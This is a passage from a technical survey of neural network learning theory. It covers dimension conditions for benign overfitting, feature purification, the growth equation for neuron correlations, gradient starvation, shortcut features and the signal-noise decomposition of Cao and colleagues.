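where δ is the allowed probability of failure and α is an upper limit on the coefficients. The bound is useful only if n/√d is small, which means that d must be much larger than n². With d = 10,000 and n = 100, n/√d equals 1 even before the constants.

The constants are large. One condition in the proof is d ≥ 1024·log(4n²/δ)·α²·n², where α is four times the logarithm of the longest training time the theorem allows. For 100 examples, δ = 0.01 and a limit of a million steps, d must be at least about 5 × 10¹¹.

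The condition on the starting weights is stricter. Cao and colleagues require the initialisation scale, multiplied by the longer of the signal and noise lengths, to lie between two limits. The lower limit is of order n/√d, the same order as the interference between noise vectors. For activation exponent q = 3, the upper limit is of order 1/(m²n), ignoring logarithms. The lower limit is below the upper one only if √d exceeds m²n², so d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴. With ten neurons of each sign and 100 examples, d must be at least about 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms. The same calculation gives 10¹⁰ for q = 4 and 10²⁰ for q = 2.5.

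For comparison, a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 photographs, so d is well below n. The proof doesn't work in so few dimensions, but the theorem's conclusion may still hold, because its conditions are only sufficient.

### Relaxing the conditions

Kou and colleagues replace the power activation with ReLU and lower the required dimension to order n², or n‖μ‖²/σ_p² if that is larger. They also remove the polynomial limit on the width, which must be at least of order log n but may grow exponentially with n. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) still requires d of order n² log n, so the quadratic condition has remained common in work on the patch model.

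Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, need the input dimension d to be only of order n, the number of examples, because they bound combinations of all the noise vectors instead of the overlap between each pair. If the noise vectors ξ_i have length about 1 and d is at least a constant multiple of n, then for any coefficients c_i, the length of Σ c_i ξ_i lies between two fixed multiples of √(Σ c_i²). When d = 4n, these multiples are roughly 0.5 and 1.5. Fitting many labels with a combination of noise vectors therefore requires large weights, even though individual pairs may overlap noticeably.

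| Analysis | Activation | Order of d | 100 examples, 10 neurons of each sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | max(0, z)³ | m⁴n⁴ | 10¹² |
| Kou and colleagues | ReLU | n², or n‖μ‖²/σ_p² if larger | 10⁴ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | leaky ReLU | n | 100 |

The last column omits constants and logarithms. For Kou and colleagues, it also assumes that the signal's length is at most 10σ_p.

Karhadkar and colleagues also change the setup. They add the signal and noise together in one vector, keep them perpendicular, and use a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, so its gradient is never zero. They train with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z) for a margin z, so an example stops affecting the weights once its margin reaches 1. They prove that if the training set is linearly separable, gradient descent fits every label with total weights not much larger than the smallest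 that a linear classifier would need. If the signal is strong, the smallest-weight solution uses it for most examples and noise only for the flipped labels. If the signal is weak, that solution uses noise throughout, and the test error is at least one in eight. This explains when the network as a whole overfits harmfully, but the analysis doesn't track individual neurons or show which ones align with the signal.

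Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, on the order of log n neurons, where n is the number of training examples, are enough for gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps to reach zero training loss with high probability. This result concerns the training loss and does not distinguish signal from noise.

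*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require a dimension significantly larger than the sample size. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) is an exception, since it keeps the dimension d fixed while the sample size n grows. It initializes most neurons so that each is active only on a tiny region of the input sphere. These neurons can fit the noise in a label without affecting predictions elsewhere, while the remaining neurons learn the overall trend. The tiny regions keep the fit of one example from disturbing the others, as near-perpendicular noise does in the patch model. But the 2025 paper's analysis is in the kernel regime, so it doesn't explain feature learning in low dimensions.

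### Sparse combinations of features

Real inputs contain many features at once. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, generate each input as

x = Mz + ξ

where M is a dictionary, a matrix whose d columns M₁, …, M_d are perpendicular features of length 1. The vector z is sparse: only about k of its d entries are non-zero, where k is less than √d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, in which every feature has a weight of similar size.

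With d = 10,000 and k = 27, and ignoring constants, a feature that is present typically has a coefficient of about 1/√27 ≈ 0.19. If the noise has a total length of 1, it adds only about 0.01 along any one feature, so a neuron that points along a single feature can filter it out with a threshold. But a linear classifier must add up all 10,000 coordinates. The noise in that sum is about 1, as large as the signal, so the classifier often errs. Aligning neurons with separate features therefore helps in this problem, unlike in the patch model.

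Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent finds such neurons, but that they are slightly impure. Each neuron ends up with large components along only a few features, and at least a constant multiple of d neurons have exactly one. Each of these also carries a dense mixture, which is a small component of order k/d along nearly every other feature:

w ≈ M_j + (k/d)·(weighted sum of all the other features)

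The mixture arises because, on average, gradient descent adds to each neuron whatever correlates with the label. The weighted sum of all features correlates with the label by definition, so each step adds a little of it, even to a neuron that starts exactly at M_j. The features are perpendicular, so overlap between them does not cause the mixture.

The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs. In the example, each of its components is about 0.003, and an input contains only 27 of the 10,000 features, so the neuron's inner product changes by a few thousandths. An attacker, however, can choose a small change to the input that contains every feature in the right proportion. A change of length 0.19 along the mixture shifts the inner product by about 0.05. The 27 active neurons, counting one per feature, all shift the output in the same direction, so it moves by about 1.4, while a typical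 output is about 1. The theorem shows that, for large d, the network classifies almost all ordinary inputs correctly but almost none that the attacker has changed, even with unlimited training data.

Adversarial training removes the mixtures by training on inputs that an algorithm has altered to raise the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this makes the network robust to input changes up to a certain length while changing the weights only slightly relative to their size. They call this feature purification. In an experiment with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave more than 80 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 0 per cent on attacked ones. After adversarial training, the figures were above 65 and 42 per cent.

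The theorem requires a number of examples polynomial in d, so it does not need more dimensions than examples. Perpendicular features and sparsity limit the interference instead. The proof also relies on artificial choices, such as raising every neuron's threshold on a fixed schedule and adding random noise inside the activation function.

### Relevant patterns among background patterns

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also build inputs from a dictionary, but most of its D patterns are unrelated to the label. The label depends only on how many of the k relevant patterns are present. For example, it could be +1 if more than half of them are present, or if an odd number are. Both labels are equally common, and each relevant pattern has the same positive correlation γ with the label. The remaining background patterns each appear independently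 with probability p_o. The SNR includes neither p_o nor γ, so it omits how often background patterns appear and how strongly a relevant pattern predicts the label.

The label depends on a count, so an ideal neuron points along the sum of all the relevant patterns. A network can compute the label exactly with 3(k + 1) neurons that all point along this sum. This task therefore requires a sum of many features, which was a weakness in the previous model.

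Gradient descent finds this direction almost immediately. If the network's output starts at zero, the first step changes a neuron's correlation with pattern M_j in proportion to the average of y·φ_j·σ′, where φ_j measures whether the pattern is present. The slope σ′ depends on all D patterns and only weakly on any small group of them. The average is therefore close to the average of y·φ_j times the average slope, a product that is positive for relevant patterns and near zero for the rest. Each background component is small, but there are so many that together they can still outweigh the signal. A second step shrinks them relative to the relevant components.

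In a simulation with 100 patterns, five of them relevant, a classifier trained on the neurons' outputs was about 52 per cent accurate after one step and about 100 per cent accurate after two. After the second step, the neurons had cosines above 0.99 with the ideal direction or its opposite. The theorem guarantees an error of ε only when the width is at least of order k¹²/ε^(3/2), where k is the number of relevant patterns. For k = 5, k¹² alone is about 240 million, but the simulated network had a width of only 300. Like the dimension condition in the patch model, this width condition is far stronger than the experiment needed.

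Shi and colleagues also show that the distribution of the inputs matters as much as the rule for the labels. If every pattern appears independently with probability one half and the label depends on whether an odd number of the relevant patterns appear, no single pattern correlates with the label, so the first gradient step has nothing to amplify. They prove that any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, including ordinary gradient descent on small batches, needs an enormous number of queries or extreme precision to do noticeably better than guessing. In the simulation, the network's accuracy fell to about chance when they removed the structure from the inputs.

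Researchers looked for a similar effect in real data by training a network on CIFAR-10 and using it to label a mixture of photographs and random Gaussian inputs. A new network trained on the mixture learned the photographs' labels well, but learned those of the Gaussian inputs more slowly and less accurately. The effect was weaker for handwritten digits. This supports the view that the input distribution affects learning, but it doesn't show that photographs are made of separate, perpendicular patterns.

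### Does the patch model assume its answer?

One objection to the patch model is that its feature is too clean. Every example contains the same vector μ, up to sign, in a patch of its own. A linear classifier that adds the two patches and takes the inner product with μ gets every label right, so the task doesn't need a neural network. Across photographs, a wheel varies in size, angle and lighting, so no single direction in pixel space represents it. A network has to build a wheel detector from several layers of simpler detectors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out such hierarchies.

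The assumption that noise is unrelated to the label is also doubtful. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) lets the noise patch depend on the label, because the noise in real data sets differs between classes. Learning some of the noise can then help the network classify new examples, which is impossible in the original model.

The patch model can be defended as a controlled test case. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), which assumes exactly perpendicular inputs, calls that assumption restrictive but a useful test bed for studying how training unfolds. In the patch model, a researcher can measure exactly how much signal and noise each neuron has learned, which is rarely possible with photographs. The outcome also depends on the SNR and the sample size. The clean feature is always available, but for some values of these two quantities,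 gradient descent provably fails to learn it and memorises the noise instead.

The defence holds for questions about which of several available directions a neuron learns and how fast. The main conclusion there, that overfitting is benign when the signal is strong and harmful when it is weak, still holds when labels are flipped, when noise overlaps with the signal, and when inputs add signal and noise together. But the objection holds for questions about how features are constructed, because a proof in the patch model can't show how a network forms a feature that no single direction in the input represents.

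## How a correlation grows, and why some grow faster

Which directions a neuron learns depends on how fast its correlation with each one grows. While the network's output is still small, a short derivation from the gradient step gives one equation for this growth.

### The growth equation

We change the patch model so that a feature can be rare or unreliable. A feature direction v appears in a fraction p of the examples, in a patch of its own, as +v or −v with equal probability. Its sign matches the label in a fraction r of those examples. The signal μ of the original model has p = r = 1. We consider a neuron with output weight 1/m and positive correlation c = w·v. Its activation function, max(0, z)^q, has slope q·z^(q−1) for positive z.

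To find how c changes, take the inner product of the gradient step with v. An example that contains +v changes c in proportion to g·y·q·c^(q−1)·‖v‖². An example that contains −v has no effect, because the slope there is zero. Early in training the loss derivative g is close to one half for every example. Among the examples with +v, a fraction r have label +1 and raise c, while the other 1 − r have label −1 and lower it, which leaves a net push of 2r − 1. Averaging over the training set gives

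c(t+1) = c(t) + η·A·c(t)^(q−1), where A = q·p·(2r − 1)·‖v‖²/(4m)

If the steps are small and time is the number of steps multiplied by η, this becomes

dc/dt = A·c^(q−1)

The constant A combines the direction's strength, how often it appears and how well it predicts the label. A feature that agrees with the label only half the time has A = 0 and does not grow on average. The other factor, c^(q−1), depends on how much of the direction the neuron already contains. Han and Huang use the same rule, without the constants, to compare optimisers.

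Dividing both sides by c^(q−1) and integrating from the starting value c0 gives, for q above 2,

c(t) = [c0^(−(q−2)) − (q−2)·A·t]^(−1/(q−2))

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the escape time

T = 1/((q−2)·A·c0^(q−2))

where the formula gives an infinite correlation. In a real network the equation fails shortly before T, because the output is no longer small and the loss derivatives start to fall. For q = 2 the solution is c0·e^(At), and for q = 1 it is c0 + At. Neither has an escape time.

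Early growth takes up most of the time before escape. With q = 3 and c0 = 0.012, the first doubling of the correlation takes about half the time needed to reach 1, and reaching 0.1 takes 89 per cent of it. A feature's length ‖v‖ affects the escape time through c0 as well as through A, because c0 is proportional to ‖v‖ for given random weights. The escape time is therefore proportional to ‖v‖^(−q), so when q = 3, doubling a feature's length cuts its escape time to an eighth.

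### Three activation functions

Suppose two neurons have starting correlations of 0.010 and 0.012 with the same direction, so both have the same A. The table shows the trailing neuron's correlation when the leading neuron's correlation reaches 1.

| Activation | Time until the leader reaches 1, in units of 1/A | Trailing correlation | Ratio of the two (1.2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (ReLU) | 0.99 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
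| q = 2 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| q = 3 | 82 | 0.057 | 17.7 |

With ReLU, both neurons' correlations grow by the same amount in the same time, so the initial gap of 0.002 becomes negligible. With q = 2, both grow by the same factor, so the gap widens to 0.17 while the ratio stays at 1.2. With q = 3, the trailing neuron has barely begun to align when the leading neuron's correlation reaches 1, and with q = 4 the trailing neuron's correlation would be only 0.018 at that point.

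The growth equation gives the reason. Since each correlation grows at the relative rate A·c^(q−2), the logarithm of the ratio c₁/c₂ changes at the rate

A·(c₁^(q−2) − c₂^(q−2))

When c₁ is ahead, its relative lead widens if q is above 2, stays constant if q = 2, and shrinks if q is below 2.

A power activation is one way to produce such growth, and depth is another. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, describe a two-layer linear network whose layers are equal. Training multiplies the gradient on both sides by the square root of the network's current matrix, so directions that are already large grow faster than small ones. In a chain of L equal weights u, the output contains the product u^L, and the gradient for each weight is the push on the product times the other L − 1 weights. Each weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to u^(L−1),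 which is the growth equation with q = L. Two linear layers give q = 2, and three give q = 3, which is enough to widen a relative lead.

### The tensor power method and the comparison lemma

The same growth appears in an older algorithm, the tensor power method. The ordinary power method finds the main direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each step multiplies the vector's component along eigenvector i by the fixed eigenvalue a_i, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates, wherever the vector started. A tensor is an array of numbers with more than two indices. When a tensor of order q is a sum of perpendicular directions with weights a_i, one step of the tensor power method replaces the component v_i by a_i·v_i^(q−1). This multiplies v_i by a_i·v_i^(q−2), which depends on v_i itself, so the outcome depends on the starting vector. With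 q = 3 and equal weights, each step squares the ratio between two components. A ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.44, then 2.07, 4.3 and 18.5. Gradient descent adds a small multiple of a_i·v_i^(q−1) to v_i instead of replacing it, but each component's relative growth still depends on a_i·v_i^(q−2).

To use this in a proof, one has to compare two correlations whose growth rates are known only approximately. Suppose x and y are positive, q is above 2, and C is a positive rate that may change over time, with

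dx/dt ≥ C·x^(q−1) and dy/dt ≤ S·C·y^(q−1)

The constant S is the advantage that y has in its growth rate. If x starts far enough ahead to make up for it,

x(0) ≥ (1 + ε)·S^(1/(q−2))·y(0)

then, for as long as x is finite,

y(t) ≤ y(0)·[1 − (1 + ε)^(−(q−2))]^(−1/(q−2))

The inequality for x implies that (q−2) times the accumulated rate, the integral of C, stays below x(0)^(−(q−2)), since otherwise x would already have become infinite. Substituting this limit into the solution for y gives the bound, which holds however large x becomes. In the example with q = 3, S = 1 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 6 × 0.010 = 0.06, close to the actual 0.057.

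Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, use a version of this lemma for discrete steps, which they prove in the appendices. Their data have k classes with two features each. Most images show both features of their class, and a small fraction show mainly one. The activation is a smoothed ReLU, which behaves like z^q for small inputs and becomes linear for larger ones. For each class they compare the largest starting correlation that any neuron has with either feature. One feature wins if its largest starting correlation exceeds the other's by the factor

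(S₂/S₁)^(1/(q−2)) · (1 + 1/log²m)

where S₁ and S₂ are the average strengths of the two features in the training data, each raised to the power q, and m is the number of neurons per class.

With 1,000 neurons per class and equally strong features, the required lead is only about 2 per cent. For q = 4, by the lemma, the losing correlation then stays below about five times its starting value, while the winning one grows from its tiny starting value to order 1.

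The exponent 1/(q−2) determines how much larger a weaker feature's starting correlation must be to make up for its smaller S. If one feature has twice the S of the other, the weaker one wins when its starting correlation is larger by a factor of more than 2 for q = 3, 1.41 for q = 4 and 1.09 for q = 10. As q approaches 2, the required factor grows without limit, so the stronger feature wins almost regardless of the start. The distribution of the random weights determines how often a weaker feature starts with a large enough correlation to win.

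### How a small fraction of neurons outgrow the rest

Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, apply this reasoning to a whole population of neurons. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is

f*(x) = a₁|w₁*·x| + … + a_d|w_d*·x|

with d perpendicular hidden directions and weights a_i of order 1/d. A wide ReLU network, in which each neuron's output weight equals its own length, learns the target with a squared loss. Rotating the space turns the hidden directions into coordinate axes, so the entry v_i of a neuron's weight vector v is its correlation with hidden direction i.

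Training first corrects the average length of the neurons and how their weights are spread over the axes, which takes of order d/η steps, ignoring logarithms. The gradient that remains for a typical neuron is much smaller. Ignoring constants, it gives

v_i(t+1) ≈ v_i(t) + η·a_i·v_i(t)³

This is the growth equation with q = 4, although the activation is an ordinary ReLU. The cube comes from averaging over the symmetric Gaussian inputs, after the lower-order parts of the loss have almost vanished. The exponent in the growth equation therefore does not always match the activation's exponent.

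Since a_i and a typical v_i² are both about 1/d, a typical neuron needs on the order of d²/η steps to escape. The first stage of training lasts only on the order of d²/(η·log d) steps, which is shorter by a logarithmic factor, so only neurons whose v_i² began above a threshold of order (log d)/d escape in time. In 10,000 dimensions, a coordinate with v_i² = (log d)/d is about three standard deviations from zero, and for a given i, about one neuron in 400 starts at least that far from zero.

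Li and colleagues prove that a neuron with exactly one coordinate clearly above the threshold ends the stage with that coordinate very large, scaling as a power of d, while every other coordinate stays below 2(log d)²/√d. The neuron is then almost perfectly aligned with one hidden direction. Neurons with two coordinates near or above the threshold could end up as mixtures, but they are far rarer than those with one. In the great majority of neurons, every squared coordinate stays at most of order (log d)/d.

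Only a small fraction of neurons escape for each direction, so the network must be wide enough for every direction to have some. Their simulation with 30 hidden directions fits this. With 100 neurons, the higher-order part of the loss stayed on a long plateau and then fell below 0.01. With 60 neurons, it was still above 0.1 after 100,000 steps.

After a second stage of training, the network's error is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q) for a small constant Q. Any kernel method with polynomially many examples has an error of at least order 1/d on some targets of this kind. The algorithm is ordinary gradient descent, except that it stops updating a neuron whose length exceeds a limit. Without that rule, the few escaping neurons could grow large enough to disturb the gradient of all the others before the stage ends.

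### Bounding the true update

The growth equation is only approximate. The true update also contains small contributions from other directions, and A drifts as the loss derivatives change. A proof therefore encloses the true correlation between two sequences that are easier to solve. Li and colleagues use

u(t+1) = u(t) + η·u(t)·(τ·u(t)² + e)

l(t+1) = l(t) + η·l(t)·(τ·l(t)² − e)

where τ is a constant times a_i and e, of order (log d)/d² up to constants, is an upper limit on everything the approximation leaves out. Both start at v_i, and as long as the limit e is valid, the true value stays between them. The two sequences are then compared with the exact solution of dx/dt = τ·x³, which is x² = 1/(1/x(0)² − 2τt). If v_i² starts above the threshold by a small amount ρ, even the lower sequence escapes in time. If it starts below by ρ, even the upper sequence stays at most of order (log³d)/d.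 The proof leaves open what happens to neurons within ρ of the threshold, so ρ has to be small enough that they are rare.

In the example with q = 3, such an argument still works if A is uncertain by 5 per cent either way. In the worst case, the leader grows as slowly as possible and the follower as fast as possible. The leader then reaches 1 after 86.7 units of time, when the follower is at most 0.11. If A is uncertain by 10 per cent, the follower might reach 1 first, and the bound fails. This matches the condition in the lemma, since 1.05/0.95 is below the starting ratio of 1.2 and 1.10/0.90 is above it.

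There is a circularity in all this. The limit e is valid only while the other correlations are small, and their smallness is part of what the proof has to establish. Induction removes the circularity. The proof lists bounds on every relevant quantity, checks them at the start, assumes that they hold at every step up to t, and uses them to show that they also hold at step t + 1. Allen-Zhu and Li's list, in simplified form, says that on most examples and at every step

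- a neuron's inner product with a patch that shows one of its class's features equals the correlation times the feature's strength in that patch, up to an error smaller than the starting scale σ0;
- its inner products with patches that show other classes' features stay of order σ0, ignoring logarithms, and those with background patches stay smaller still;
- neurons whose starting correlations were clearly below the largest ones never grow beyond order σ0, again ignoring logarithms.

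The gradient along a feature splits into a main term and cross-terms from the other patches. Allen-Zhu and Li bound each cross-term by counting patches. A background patch contains at most a small amount γ of any feature, and the neuron's slope there is tiny because the activation raises small inner products to a high power. With their example values (q = 4, σ0 = 1/√k, γ = 1/k^1.5 and k² patches), and ignoring logarithms, the main term begins at order k^(−1.5). The background patches together contribute at most order k^(−2.5), and the patches with other classes' features at most k^(−2.8). The cross-terms are therefore smaller than the main term by a factor of about k, the number of classes. With q = 1, the slope would not shrink with the inner product, so the background would not be suppressed in this way.

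Small errors can still accumulate over a long training run. The random noise in each patch has a tiny component along every feature, which shrinks as 1/√d in dimension d, and each step can add some of it to the weights. The proof controls this by simply requiring √d to exceed the training time ηT by a factor polynomial in k, so d must exceed the square of the training time, which is far more than an experiment needs.

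Sometimes the bound itself loosens as training proceeds. For the neurons that stay small, Li and colleagues prove that every squared coordinate is at most c_t/d at step t, where the sequence c_t obeys

c_{t+1} ≤ (1 + η·K·c_t/d²)·c_t

for a constant K. The allowed increase per step is proportional to c_t², so the upper limit follows the growth equation with q = 3 and has an escape time of its own, at d²/(K·c₀·η) steps. The proof has to end the first stage before then. It ends in time because the neurons that started above the threshold escape sooner.

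### Why the trailing correlations stop

Even with long training, a network may never learn a predictive feature whose correlation grows more slowly than another's. Once one feature gives an example a large margin, the loss derivative g is close to zero for that example, so the example contributes almost nothing to the gradient for any feature, including ones the network has not learned. The start of training can therefore affect which predictive features the network learns, as well as the order in which it learns them.

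Suppose two features both appear in every example and always match the label, each has its own neuron, and the network treats the two labels symmetrically. All examples then have the same margin, so g is a common factor in both growth equations, and we can remove it by rescaling time so that it passes at a rate proportional to g. In rescaled time, both correlations follow the original equation exactly. If q = 3 and the correlations start at 0.012 and 0.010, the larger one would become infinite at rescaled time 83.3. But as it grows, the margin grows and g falls exponentially, so rescaled time slows down and never reaches 83.3. The smaller correlation therefore always stays below 1/(100 − 83.3) = 0.06. With q = 2 or q = 1, the smaller correlation stays at least 83 per cent as large as the larger one, and the network learns both features.

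Starvation therefore removes the weaker feature entirely only when amplification has already created a large gap between it and the stronger one. The smoothed ReLU of Allen-Zhu and Li becomes linear for larger inputs, so the largest correlation no longer grows toward infinity and the limit of 0.06 is not absolute. But because g falls exponentially with the margin, advancing the clock much further would take exponentially many steps.

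They give the example of a class of images in which 80 per cent show both features, 10 per cent only the first and 10 per cent only the second. If the network learns the first feature, it soon classifies 90 per cent of the images with a large margin. If that margin is 5, the push on the second feature falls to about an eighth of its initial value, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent of images that show only that feature. Because there are so few of these images, the network memorises their noise before it learns the second feature. They prove that, for k classes, the trained network classifies every training image correctly but gets about half of the one-feature test images wrong.

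*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one. The paper named this effect *gradient starvation*.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined starvation for networks in the kernel regime trained with the logistic loss and weight decay. They define a feature as a principal direction of the output's gradients over the training examples, with each gradient multiplied by its example's label. A feature is therefore not a direction in input space, and no neuron has to turn towards it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker if the features share examples to a small degree. Features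 that share no examples are learned independently.

This result shows that starvation can occur without amplification, since a network in the kernel regime has fixed features and no growing lead. The same happens in a linear classifier. Suppose every input is the label times the vector (s₁, s₂). Gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (s₁, s₂), so the second coordinate supplies a share s₂²/(s₁² + s₂²) of the margin. This share is one half when the strengths are equal and one tenth when s₁ is three times s₂. Training stops making progress when the total margin is large, whichever coordinate supplies it.

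### A misleading feature

Both mechanisms matter most when the fastest-growing feature is the wrong one. A photograph's background, for example, may match the label in most training images but fail to match it in new ones. Suppose the true feature has length 1, is present in every example and always matches the label. A misleading feature, or shortcut, has length 2 and is also always present, but it matches the label in only a fraction r of the examples. Let q = 3, and measure time so that the true feature has A = 1. With a starting correlation of 0.010, the true feature would escape at time 100 on its own.

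The shortcut starts at 0.020, because it is twice as long, and has A = 4(2r − 1). For r = 0.9 it escapes at time 15.6. It stops growing when the pushes from the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong cancel, which happens when its margins on them are plus and minus log(r/(1 − r)), or about 2.2. At that point g is 0.1 on the examples it gets right and 0.9 on those it gets wrong. The average g has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, so the push on the true feature is 36 per cent of its initial value. In general, the remaining fraction is 4r(1 − r).

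| Shortcut matches the label in | Shortcut escapes at | Push left on the true feature | True feature escapes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of examples | 25 | 75% | 125 |
| 90% | 15.6 | 36% | 250 |
| 99% | 12.8 | 4% | 2,200 |
| 100% | 12.5 | falls to zero | never |

A shortcut with many exceptions only delays the true feature, but one with few exceptions delays it so long that training will probably stop before the network learns it. If there are no exceptions, the true feature's correlation never exceeds 0.0114, even though it is a perfect predictor that the network could have used. Frequency has a similar effect to strength. If the true feature appeared in only a fifth of the examples, its A would be a fifth as large and it would start even further behind.

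These figures assume that the shortcut's margins settle at once and that only the true feature can fit the exceptions. A real network can also fit the exceptions by memorising their noise, which removes the remaining gradient towards the true feature. The figures for 90 and 99 per cent are therefore optimistic when the exceptions are few and the dimension is high.

Pezeshki and colleagues observed a similar preference in a network that was not designed to be in the kernel regime. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on two curved groups of points in the plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the groups by a small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close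 to the data. Training for longer, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs did restore it. In their theory, this penalty makes the loss derivative of each example evolve independently of the others, so learning a strong feature no longer hinders learning a weak one from the same examples. They also note that starvation can help when the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that would only add errors.

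## The signal-noise decomposition and its proof

Amplification can decide which of two features a neuron learns, and also whether it learns a feature at all or fits the noise in individual training examples instead. Cao and colleagues analysed the choice between feature (the signal) and noise in the patch model, for the activation max(0, z)^q with q above 2. They reduced the training of the whole network to a few sequences of numbers and derived the condition under which the network learns the signal rather than the noise.

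### Writing a neuron as signal plus noise

Let j be the sign of a neuron's output weight. After t steps of gradient descent, the neuron's weight vector is

w(t) = w(0) + j·γ(t)·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i(t)·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. Each neuron has one signal coefficient γ and one noise coefficient ρ_i for each training example i, and all start at zero. Only one set of coefficients fits a given w(t), because μ and the noise vectors are linearly independent when d exceeds n.

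Because each term is divided by the squared length of its vector, γ is the change in the neuron's correlation with jμ, and ρ_i is the change in w·ξ_i, apart from small interference from other noise vectors. For example, if μ = (2, 0, 0) and ξ₁ = (0, 3, 4), then γ = 1 adds (0.5, 0, 0) to a neuron with j = +1, and ρ₁ = 1 adds (0, 0.12, 0.16). Each addition raises the neuron's correlation with the corresponding vector by exactly 1.

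Substituting the gradient step into the decomposition gives three update rules:

γ(t+1) = γ(t) + (η/(nm)) · Σ_i g_i · σ′(w·y_iμ) · ‖μ‖²

ρ_i(t+1) = ρ_i(t) + (η/(nm)) · g_i · σ′(w·ξ_i) · ‖ξ_i‖², if y_i = j

ρ_i(t+1) = ρ_i(t) − (η/(nm)) · g_i · σ′(w·ξ_i) · ‖ξ_i‖², if y_i = −j

The loss derivative g_i, the slope σ′ and the squared lengths are never negative, so γ never decreases, and neither does ρ_i when the example's label matches the neuron's sign. When the label does not match, ρ_i can only decrease, and it stops changing once w·ξ_i becomes negative, because the slope is then zero. A negative ρ_i therefore stays about as small in magnitude as the starting correlations, and only γ and the positive ρ_i can become large.

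γ can rise in a neuron that is not learning the signal. A neuron with j = +1 and a starting correlation of −0.01 with μ is active on the examples that contain −μ. Updates from these examples raise γ and move the correlation towards zero, where the slope vanishes. With small steps, this neuron's γ never exceeds 0.01. About half of the neurons start with a correlation of the wrong sign, so the theorems concern the largest γ among the neurons with each value of j.

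Each coefficient moves in only one direction during training, but the inner products w·ξ_i can rise and fall. Suppose two noise vectors of length 1 have an inner product of −0.1, both labels match the neuron's sign, and the network already fits the first example but not the second. If training raises ρ₂ by 0.5, then w·ξ₁ falls by 0.05 while ρ₁ stays the same. A proof based on inner products would have to show that many such small drops don't add up to a large one. A coefficient that gets ahead early in training never shrinks, so a proof that it stays ahead only has to limit how fast the others grow.

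### The race between signal and noise

Consider a neuron with a positive output weight, a positive correlation c_s with μ, and a positive correlation c_n with the noise vector of one example labelled +1. About n/2 examples push the neuron along μ, but only one pushes it along that noise vector. While the loss derivatives are still about one half, and ignoring interference, both correlations follow the growth equation:

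dc_s/dt = (q‖μ‖²/(4m)) · c_s^(q−1)

dc_n/dt = (qσ_p²d/(2nm)) · c_n^(q−1)

The constant for the signal is n·SNR²/2 times the constant for the noise. But when the SNR is below 1, the noise starts ahead, because the typical starting correlations are σ0‖μ‖ for the signal and σ0σ_p√d for the noise. Putting these values into the formula for the escape time gives

T_noise/T_signal = (n·SNR²/2) · SNR^(q−2) = ½ · n·SNR^q

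The learning rate, the number of neurons and σ0 cancel. Two of the q powers of SNR come from each push being proportional to the squared length of its vector, and the other q − 2 come from the difference in starting correlations, which the activation amplifies.

The table shows the results of these formulas for q = 3 and 1,000 examples, with noise vectors of length 1 and both correlations starting at their typical values. Times are in units of m/(ησ0) steps.

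| SNR | n·SNR³ | Signal escapes at | Noise escapes at | Growth of the slower one by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 167 | 667 | noise, 33% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,333 | 667 | signal, 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 10,667 | 667 | signal, 7% |

At an SNR of 0.2, the signal correlation escapes its small initial value first, when the noise correlations have grown by only a third. At 0.05, the noise correlations escape first, and the signal correlation has barely grown by then. If the activation's slope were the same for both, the signal would have grown faster at 0.05, but the noise correlation starts 20 times as large, and with q = 3 the slope is proportional to the square of the correlation.

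At an SNR below 1, the network needs on the order of SNR^(−q) examples to learn the signal faster than it memorizes the noise. At an SNR of 0.1, this is about 1,000 examples for q = 3 and 10,000 for q = 4.

These requirements come from gradient descent on this network, since the data contain enough information to find the signal with far fewer examples. At an SNR of 0.05, adding the two patches of each training input, multiplying by the label and averaging over the 1,000 examples gives μ plus noise about 0.63 times as long as μ. In a million dimensions, a linear classifier with this average as its weight vector almost never errs, because its mean output for each label is about 79 standard deviations from the decision boundary. The network fails on the same data because its activation amplifies the noise's initial advantage over the signal.

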